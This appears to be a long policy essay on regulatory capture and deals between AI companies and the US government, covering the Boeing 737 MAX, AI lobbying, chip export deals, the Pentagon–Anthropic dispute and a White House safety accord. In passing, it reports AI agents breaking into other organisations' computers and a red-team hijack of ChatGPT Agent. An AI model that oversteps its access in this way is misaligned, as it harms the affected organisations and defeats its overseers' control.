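Stigler proposed working out a rule's true purpose by looking at who gained from it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this makes capture far too easy to find, because almost any rule benefits somebody. They ask anyone who alleges capture to give a clear account of the public interest, which critics could challenge, and to show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They also ask for evidence that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

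Some famous examples of companies shaping regulation have little evidence behind them. In 1927 American regulators refused to open more radio frequencies to broadcasters, and later writers blamed the existing stations, which wanted less competition. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a closer study found essentially no evidence for this explanation. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

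Regulatory capture comes in degrees. Suppose a rule brings benefits of $10 billion and costs $4 billion. If lobbying removes $3 billion of the benefits, the rule is still worth keeping, which Carpenter and Moss call weak capture. If lobbying removes $7 billion, the public would be better off without the rule, which they call strong capture. They suspect strong capture is rare, and they think companies now try to weaken rules more often than to use them against competitors.

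The public interest is the hardest part to define. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one could define it by the laws a legislature has passed, and ask whether regulators depart from them. This works well for an agency with a clear legal duty to keep aircraft safe, but badly for frontier AI, because an industry that prevents a law from passing leaves no law to compare its conduct with.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

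The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new type of airliner, but it has never had enough engineers to check each part itself. It therefore lets manufacturers' employees approve much of the work on its behalf. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees were doing this, and an FAA office of around 45 people supervised them. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

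Boeing started developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus. Its engines were larger and mounted further forward, which could push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down automatically. During development, engineers increased how far MCAS could move the tail's horizontal stabiliser at a time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly if that sensor failed.

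Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. In 2016 a Boeing pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who set training requirements did not know how powerful MCAS had become. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived them, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation. (A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud in 2022.)

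On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond to such a failure. In December it estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the United States followed two days later.

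Some of the evidence points to regulatory capture. The public interest is clear, since the law requires the FAA to put safety first. Boeing's intention to avoid costly training is well documented, and it succeeded until the crashes. A congressional investigation also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour on other safety questions, including the protection of the MAX's rudder cables. But the officials who approved the training did not know the facts, and officials whom a company has deceived are not necessarily captured. Delegation made the deception easier because so few people outside Boeing were in a position to notice it.

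Boeing's lobbying played a smaller part than critics sometimes suggest. The company supported a law that expanded delegation further, but President Trump signed it in October 2018, about nineteen months after the FAA had certified the MAX. Delegation was already decades old, and American airlines had become very safe under it. By Carpenter and Moss's definition, the FAA's certification of the MAX was probably a case of weak capture, because having no certification at all would have been worse. Weak capture was still enough to allow two crashes that killed 346 people before the aircraft was grounded.

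### What two studies of AI found

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews that the lead researcher conducted in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society. Most of the experts were American, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The researcher showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

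| Channel | Interviews that raised it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would let China win |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories that need computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Presenting industry engineers as the only real experts |
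| Media capture | 7 | Sponsoring articles and hosting events with news outlets |

Most of the experts feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening or would work. One said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model already costs a billion dollars. Most of the experts believed that the industry had not yet captured American AI policy.

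Seventeen interviews are enough to identify methods of influence but not to measure how common or effective they are. The researchers did not choose the experts at random, and showing them a list may have prompted some of their answers. The interviews also took place nearly three years ago, before the United States had any law aimed at frontier AI safety.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 "capture mechanisms", such as lobbying, bribery and hyping technology, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles.

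The study cannot show how much capture there is. Twenty-five of the articles came from a discussion forum where researchers had been sharing stories about the subject. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and only 3% of the second, so the results depended heavily on which articles were chosen. Two people read each article separately and initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

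Many of the 249 instances would fail Carpenter and Moss's test. Birhane and colleagues count breaking a copyright or privacy law as a capture mechanism, for example, even if the company influenced no official. They also count a government repeating the industry's arguments, though it may do so because the arguments are right. They acknowledge that their study is descriptive and cannot link any mechanism to a change in regulation. The study is therefore a useful catalogue of what to look for but gives little support to their claim that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency.

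Neither study was designed to test whether influence changed a rule, but both mention a case where it may have. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser and shareholder at the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for looser rules for such companies in the EU's AI Act. France, Germany and Italy then opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023. The final law kept those rules but exempted open-source models from some of them, unless the models posed a systemic risk. Mistral appears to have got part of what it wanted, though the French government had its own reasons to protect a national champion.

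### What the companies spend

American companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. OpenAI reported $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic reported $280,000, $720,000 and about $3 million in the same years. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, much of it on subjects other than AI. The reports list the bills a company lobbied on but not the changes it asked for. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

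Election spending has grown faster. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict AI rules, especially at the state level. Federal filings show about $25 million from the firm and about $25 million from Brockman and his wife in 2025. The group put its total for the year at $125 million, which apparently included pledges. Meta put $65 million into its own committees, which focus on state elections.

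On the other side, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group led by two former members of Congress that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group hoped to raise $50 million to $75 million. Leading the Future and Meta had already promised more than twice that, nine months before the midterm elections. These sums are large for a single issue but small beside the $250 million that Elon Musk gave to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election, according to Birhane and colleagues.

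Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's frontier AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Such a campaign can influence policy even if the candidate wins, because other legislators can see that sponsoring a similar bill might make them targets too.

Groups that worry about extinction have wealthy supporters too. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic, has funded much of the field of AI safety through his foundation, Open Philanthropy, which also paid for fellowships that placed AI specialists in congressional offices. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to warn the public about AI and deserve scepticism, but argues that the industry insiders and political groups attacking them have received much less scrutiny.

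### The attempt to override state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to exempt AI companies from state regulation if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. It counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures and warned that differing state rules would help China. Google also asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

Two months later, Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws to a huge tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, later said she had not known about the AI provision and would have voted against the bill if she had. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt the ban. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed it as too blunt.

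Forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors objected to the ban, as did campaigners for child safety and musicians worried about AI copies of their voices. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An attempt to put a similar measure into the annual defence bill failed in December.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump gave the industry some of what Congress had refused. He signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states with burdensome ones. A president cannot repeal state laws, although Birhane and colleagues describe the order as a ban on state AI regulation. California's law on frontier AI took effect three weeks after the order, and New York's governor signed a similar one in December.

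The first draft of the ban, in the House bill, is a fairly good example of attempted capture. The companies' intention is on record, and the draft would have blocked the California and New York laws without replacing them with a single national safety standard, which could well be better for the public than fifty different ones. It is harder to say how far the companies caused the executive order, because the president's advisers already wanted lighter rules and governments have their own reasons to favour the industry.

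The Senate vote also shows a limit to Olson's argument. The public was no better organised in July than in May, but state officials had a direct interest in keeping their powers, and they knew how to lobby. Companies do best when few people are paying attention, as happened in the House, where at least one member voted for the ban without noticing it.

### Are the warnings themselves a form of capture?

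Many critics accuse AI companies of the opposite tactic. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, writes that the companies use unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, points out that the chief executives called for a slowdown just as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms. She writes that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction conveniently draws attention away from harms AI already causes.

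The charge that companies shape safety rules to their own advantage is most convincing when it does not assume that anyone is lying. Safety rules often have fixed costs, which large companies can afford more easily. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of the 2010 banking reforms, which aimed to make banks safer but also drove many small banks out of business. If complying with an AI law cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would pay half. Frightened lawmakers who lack expertise will also turn to experts, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that these experts mostly work for the dominant companies. A sincere company could therefore end up with rules that suit it simply by recommending what it already does.

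There is some evidence that AI companies try to shape the rules meant to restrain them. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the Senate that the government should license the most capable AI models. One expert Wei's team interviewed thought that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that competitors have to adopt those practices while the large companies spend nothing extra.

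Alexander replied to the charge in October 2026. He cites the concern of outside researchers, Amodei's early warnings, and people who have risked a great deal of money to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though this could have cost him about $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so financial interest doesn't always lead people to give warnings.

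He also describes an early dispute inside OpenAI. In 2017 Amodei, then an employee, hired the lawyer Page Hedley to advise on policy. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI companies that would prevent an arms race and eventually work with an international body. According to Hedley, Greg Brockman kept asking how the plan would help OpenAI raise money and win. If this account is accurate, Amodei was already promoting an idea much like his 2026 proposal, against his employer's commercial interest.

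Alexander also argues that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". This seems right about the crudest version. A company that only wanted to keep out competitors could talk about fraud or child safety instead of telling customers that its product might kill them. Anthropic and OpenAI have also faced an antitrust lawsuit and White House accusations of "moat-digging" because of the warnings.

These arguments are strong evidence that the fear is genuine, but they do much less to answer the charge that sincere people may still propose rules that happen to protect their companies. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the people giving the warnings believe them, but says this is no reason for others to. He is right that sincerity proves little about the size of the danger. But the danger doesn't depend on the companies' motives either, and the views of independent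 researchers are better evidence about it than those of chief executives.

### How to tell the two kinds of capture apart

A company could try to weaken safety rules, or it could try to use them to exclude rivals. The most useful evidence is the detailed wording it asks for. A company that wants weaker rules will ask for lower fines, narrower definitions, voluntary standards or the removal of state laws. One that wants to exclude rivals will ask for licences and fixed costs that apply to small developers too, or for limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. The last of these matters most, because a start-up that cannot afford to train a frontier model can still compete by adapting a free one. (Restricting such models might also be justified on safety grounds, since nobody can recall them after release.)

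California's frontier AI law puts its main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. Anthropic's support for it is poor evidence of a plan to exclude small competitors, since the law leaves them almost untouched. Support for a limit on the pace of development is more suspicious, because such a limit could keep the leading companies ahead. The suspicion would weaken if Anthropic still supported the limit after falling behind, or accepted one that let smaller rivals catch up.

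Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, share prices could provide another test. If a strict rule protects the leaders, their shares should rise and small rivals should lose value when the rule becomes more likely to pass. If it mainly restrains the leaders, their shares should fall. A consistent pattern over several bills would be informative, but a single day's price movement would prove little.

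So far, most of the evidence points to companies weakening the rules. Most of the experts in Wei's study feared this, the House bill would have done it, and most of the known election money has supported it. In May 2025, Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", two years after he had proposed licensing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is sceptical of a central AI regulator, notes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. Anthropic is the main exception because it has spent money to support regulation, but only its detailed requests can show whether it wants stricter rules for itself or mainly for others.

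### Protecting regulators

Deregulation is one traditional remedy for regulatory capture, since a company cannot capture a rule that doesn't exist. It makes sense if a rule does more harm than good or serves only to exclude competitors. But if companies are trying to weaken or prevent safety rules, abolishing the rules gives them what they want. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, argues that the government should regulate AI without leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

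An AI regulator needs its own experts to check what companies tell it. The FAA office supervising Boeing had about one employee for every 33 people it supervised, and an AI regulator with a similar ratio would have to take most of what it heard on trust. Hiring 200 specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $200 million annually, about 0.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue. A fee on AI companies could easily pay for this, but an agency that depends on the industry's fees may become reluctant to slow the industry down. Critics make this complaint about the US Food and Drug Administration, which gets nearly half of its budget from fees. Congress could reduce the problem by setting the fee in law and giving the agency its money whether or not it approves any models.

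Moss and Carpenter list further protections that regulators already use or could adopt. Agencies can publish draft rules and answer public comments, courts can review the results, and some officials can be assigned to argue against the agency's preferred decision. Moss and Carpenter also recommend reviewing an agency's failures to act. Such reviews would be especially useful for AI, because a company that persuades officials to do nothing leaves no decision for anyone to challenge.

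Many of Wei's experts doubted that disclosing lobbyists' meetings would achieve much by itself. Wei and colleagues also recommend giving groups outside the industry more access to policymaking. One expert thought the stage before anyone drafts a law might matter most, because it determines what the draft will look like. But consultation takes time, and a rule that arrives two years late may cover models nobody uses any more.

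Limits on moving between government and industry pose a similar difficulty. A long waiting period before a regulator can join an AI company would weaken the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also discourage the best engineers from working for the government, which already pays far less. After the MAX crashes, Congress still let company employees approve work on the FAA's behalf, but it gave the FAA more control over which employees could do so and made it illegal for managers to pressure them. The law could protect AI companies' safety testers in the same way and require them to report directly to the government, even before the government had enough experts to repeat their tests.

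## Deals between companies and governments

When an official gives a company what it wants, the government may be getting something in return, so the official has not necessarily been captured. In a political deal, a government gives permission, contracts or lighter rules in exchange for money, support or cooperation, and both sides know what they are trading. For example, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, haggled with President Trump over a percentage, and Trump described the conversation to reporters. Boeing's pilots, by contrast, hid the power of the 737 MAX's software from the FAA.

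### What each side can offer

Governments decide who may export chips or sell to the armed forces, and can shield a company from foreign rivals or from the laws of individual states. In return, a company can offer revenue, domestic investment, military technology and public support, including campaign money. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI and national security mentions agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on the military's classified networks. It also credits the president with historic private investment in AI infrastructure.

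In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that bargaining can solve the problem of harm to others if everyone affected can take part at little cost. The people downstream of the dye factory lose $3 million a year from waste that would cost $1 million to treat. If they paid the factory $2 million to treat it, both sides would be better off. But if the factory instead buys a permit from the mayor of a town upstream for $500,000, it saves $500,000 compared with treating the waste, the town gains $500,000, and the people downstream still lose $3 million.

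A deal over a dangerous technology can leave out most of the world in the same way. Suppose an American company expects to earn $40 billion from a sale that raises the risk of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point, an expected loss of $100 billion. The US government approves the sale in return for a quarter of the profit. Americans produce about a quarter of the world's output, so suppose they would also bear a quarter of the loss. Americans as a whole would then gain an expected $15 billion, while everyone else would lose an expected $75 billion. Even an honest, well-informed government devoted to its voters could agree to this deal.

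The payment does not lower the risk. It may make the government less willing to refuse the next sale, because refusing would now cost the Treasury $10 billion.

Four recent American cases show how such bargains work in practice:

| Case | What the government offered | What it wanted | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chips | Export licences | 15%, later 25%, of sales to China | No sales of those chips to China |
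| Access framework | In practice, permission to release a model | Early access to the model | Possibly a forced withdrawal |
| Pentagon contract | Up to $200 million | Any lawful military use | Loss of federal business and a security designation |
| White House Accord | Public backing and no new rules | Monitoring and audits | No stated penalty |

### A share of Nvidia's sales to China

The United States has barred Nvidia from selling its leading AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the rules, but in April 2025 it revealed that this chip would need a licence too, as Fortune (2025) reported. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China in return for licences. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had negotiated a lower share.

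A tax on a dangerous product can make sense if the rate reflects the harm, but this rate came from haggling. In April the government had told Nvidia it was worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and the 15% payment does not make them less useful in one.

The deal was also legally doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 law forbids the government from charging for export licence applications. But American courts usually hear a case only from someone who has suffered a direct injury, and the two companies that would have paid had agreed to do so. Little money was at stake in the end, because Nvidia sold only about $60 million of H20 chips under the licences, and the government's 15% share of that would have been about $9 million.

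In December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a chip roughly six times as powerful as the H20, in exchange for a 25% share of the sales for the US government. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips, which are made in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect its share as an import tariff. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story.

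Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, or about 2% of the roughly $108 billion in total revenue it had forecast for that quarter. If the tariff applied to the full price, the US government collected about $600 million, which is less than it spends in an hour. In November Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang as interim chief executive, announced that the shipments had stopped but did not explain why.

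Critics of the sales wanted to deny Chinese AI companies computing power and preserve the American lead. More chips in China would also make it riskier to slow AI development in the United States, because Chinese companies could catch up sooner. Huang thought giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" and would encourage China to develop its own chips. If he was right, selling chips might keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and give the US government something to bargain with later. But neither argument is a reason to let a payment decide whether to sell the chips.

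The American licences carried security conditions, but Beijing limited the deal's effect more than Washington did. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and by November around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each buyer's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Chinese companies could still use those chips in data centres abroad.

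Some officials have their own money at stake in AI policy. In November 2025 the *New York Times* counted 708 technology investments in the financial disclosures of David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. The White House had given Sacks ethics waivers, which stated that he had sold or was selling most of his AI and cryptocurrency holdings. His spokeswoman called the suggestion of a conflict of interest false.

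The newspaper had also examined a May 2025 agreement to let the United Arab Emirates buy hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Two weeks earlier, an Emirati state-backed fund had said it would use a digital currency from the Trump family's company for a $2 billion investment. The reporters found no evidence that anyone had explicitly traded one deal for the other. Even without such a trade, the investment makes it harder to know whether officials weighed the danger of the chips separately from the family's business interests.

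### Early access to new models

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which AI companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

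A forced withdrawal is a much stronger threat than the fines in existing AI laws. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $183 million a day. If the two models brought in a quarter of that, losing them for 19 days would cost the company about $870 million in revenue. The maximum fine under California's frontier AI law is $1 million per violation. A company that has seen a competitor forced to withdraw its models is likely to cooperate with a nominally voluntary request.

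Early access can reduce the danger if the testers find a serious problem and the company has to fix it. But a check before public release might not have covered the internal OpenAI model behind the Medicare breach.

The terms are also secret. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the White House reviewed its framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August but would not release it. In September a group of AI policy advocates asked the president to publish it and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). *The Information* reported in November that the administration was still refusing to publish the framework.

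There are good reasons to keep some test details secret, since a description of how a model helped design a pathogen could be dangerous. It is harder to justify hiding which abilities would block a model's release, who decides, and how a company can appeal. Unless those rules are public, outsiders cannot check whether officials treat a company they are fighting in court the same way as its competitors.

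The government both buys these models and judges their safety. An official who wants a powerful new model for the armed forces may be reluctant to find that it needs six more months of work.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic did not want its models used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Talks over these terms failed in February 2026. Nolan reports that Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk". Congress had created that label mainly for suppliers whose products a foreign enemy might sabotage.

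OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified military networks within hours. It said the agreement contained similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so its position may have been closer to Anthropic's than the outcome suggests. But the Pentagon did not have to wait for Anthropic to change its mind, because a competitor was ready to sign.

The dispute led to two court cases because the government had used two laws. In August a federal court in California largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk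 Designation Upheld*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The $200 million contract equals only about 0.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue, but the designation could cost the company far more. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that other customers may delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, and that its reputation may suffer regardless of who wins in court.

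The government has a reasonable argument. An army cannot rely on a supplier that might change or switch off its software during a war. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If Anthropic is allowed to forbid the use of its software in autonomous weapons, another company could forbid a use that the country needs to defend itself.

However, the government could have bought from another company without punishing Anthropic, and the punishment gives every AI company a reason not to ask for limits. The appeals court's reasoning is also a problem for safety, because a developer needs to be able to correct or shut down a model that behaves dangerously. If the government treats that ability as a threat, companies may give it up in the settings where a failure could do the most harm. Neither surveillance nor the autonomous weapons available now would cause human extinction,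 but future disputes may concern much more capable systems.

### The White House Accord

Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after a summer in which several companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems. Five of the companies develop frontier models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Musk's xAI), and the sixth is Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An external auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of directors should receive the results and make sure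 the company fixes any problems.

The Accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws might make sense later. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei signed the Accord but called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

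The deal let the companies avoid new rules and cite the president's approval, and it let the president respond to public alarm without slowing an industry he wanted to lead the world. He also set up a task force to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. One of its jobs is to prevent "overregulation", according to *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle.

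On 3 December the task force met the companies and agreed dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. It must have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" to hold the board committee's first review by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

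The board committee could make it harder for executives to ignore safety warnings, because under the Accord directors would hear directly from the safety team and the auditor. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's agents started breaking into other organisations' computers.

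When a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested the effect of this in an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The government could use the same method for AI companies, although far fewer people know how to audit a frontier model than factory emissions.

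The Accord also leaves each company free to decide how fast to develop AI. In Gan's model of three racing companies, making safety research a quarter more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the companies kept the same speed. But they respond by racing faster, so the chance falls only to 66%. Gan adds that turning the Accord's four layers into law would make them binding but would not limit how fast companies develop AI.

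### The case for deals

Deals are quicker to make than laws. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. The six companies signed the Accord less than three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A government can also revise a deal as soon as the technology changes, while a detailed statute may become outdated before it takes effect.

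Deals can also secure testing that no American statute requires. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a federal institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models before and after release. In 2025, the center's researchers found a way to take control of the computer systems that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was using for a customer. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the weakness within one business day.

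Companies can't run some tests without the government. Anthropic can't check whether a model reveals nuclear secrets, because the information it would need to judge the answers is classified. It therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, on a filter for dangerous conversations. In early tests the filter was 96% accurate.

Companies do not always keep voluntary promises. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public disclosures to score how well 16 companies had followed their safety commitments to the Biden White House. The average score was a little over half. For protecting model weights (the files that would let a thief run the model), it was 17%. Some companies may have protected their models without publishing how, so the true figures could be higher.

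Voluntary deals probably work best for precautions that do little harm to a company's business. Letting government researchers look for weaknesses in a product costs little and improves it. A company that delayed a product by a year would lose customers and perhaps its lead, so a government is unlikely to get such a delay without a threat or a rule that also binds competitors.

### Do states choose better?

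If profit were the main reason for taking grave risks, governments should be much more careful than companies. The history of weapons suggests otherwise.

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons. Within about two years it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly developed them. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, a senior official who moved to the United States in 1992, said the programme could produce tonnes of smallpox virus a year, though historians have questioned some of his claims.

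The Soviet Union itself had proposed the worldwide eradication of smallpox in 1958. After the World Health Organization declared success in 1980, countries stopped vaccinating, so the stored virus became more dangerous every year. Smallpox killed about three in ten of the people it infected, so it threatens mass death rather than extinction. The programme earned no profit for shareholders, and it deliberately made diseases more dangerous, which drug companies have no obvious commercial reason to do.

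Soviet officials also hid the programme's accidents. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992, 13 years later. By comparison, OpenAI told Australia about its agent's break-in after 83 days.

Nuclear testing shows that democracies can be reckless too. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers expected a force of about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it reached 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that more than half of the lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

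Five countries exploded about 500 nuclear devices in the atmosphere between 1945 and 1980. A 1991 study for International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, estimated that the fallout would cause about 430,000 cancer deaths by 2000. The estimate assumes that even tiny doses of radiation cause some cancers, which is difficult to prove. Most of the people exposed lived in countries that had no say in the tests.

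Victims can find it even harder to sue a government than a company. In 1984 a federal judge ordered the United States to compensate some people who had developed cancer downwind of the Nevada nuclear test site. An appeals court overturned the decision in 1987 because American law protects the government from lawsuits over policy choices. Congress set up a compensation fund in 1990, nearly four decades after the first Nevada tests.

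Governments took these risks mainly because they feared each other, so removing the profit motive would still leave a strong reason to race. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus. A state-owned AI company would no longer have to satisfy investors, but it might still rush to stay ahead of China, and it could classify its accidents.

The comparison is a little unfair to governments. They took on the most dangerous military technologies, which private companies had neither the money nor the permission to build, so we do not know how companies would have behaved with hydrogen bombs. Governments have also sometimes given up or restricted dangerous weapons. Richard Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests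 in the atmosphere, partly because the public was worried about fallout. Governments can also make competing companies stop dangerous work, which a company cannot do.

If officials want AI for national power and companies want to sell it, a deal between them gives each side less reason to restrain the other.

### Open terms, statutes and treaties

Publishing the terms of a deal would let the people at risk see what their government had accepted, though it would not give them a vote. For the access framework, the government could publish the abilities it tests for and the results that would block a release, while keeping dangerous technical details secret. For the chip sales, it could explain why 25% was the right price and publish its estimate of how the chips would affect Chinese AI, or acknowledge that it had never made one.

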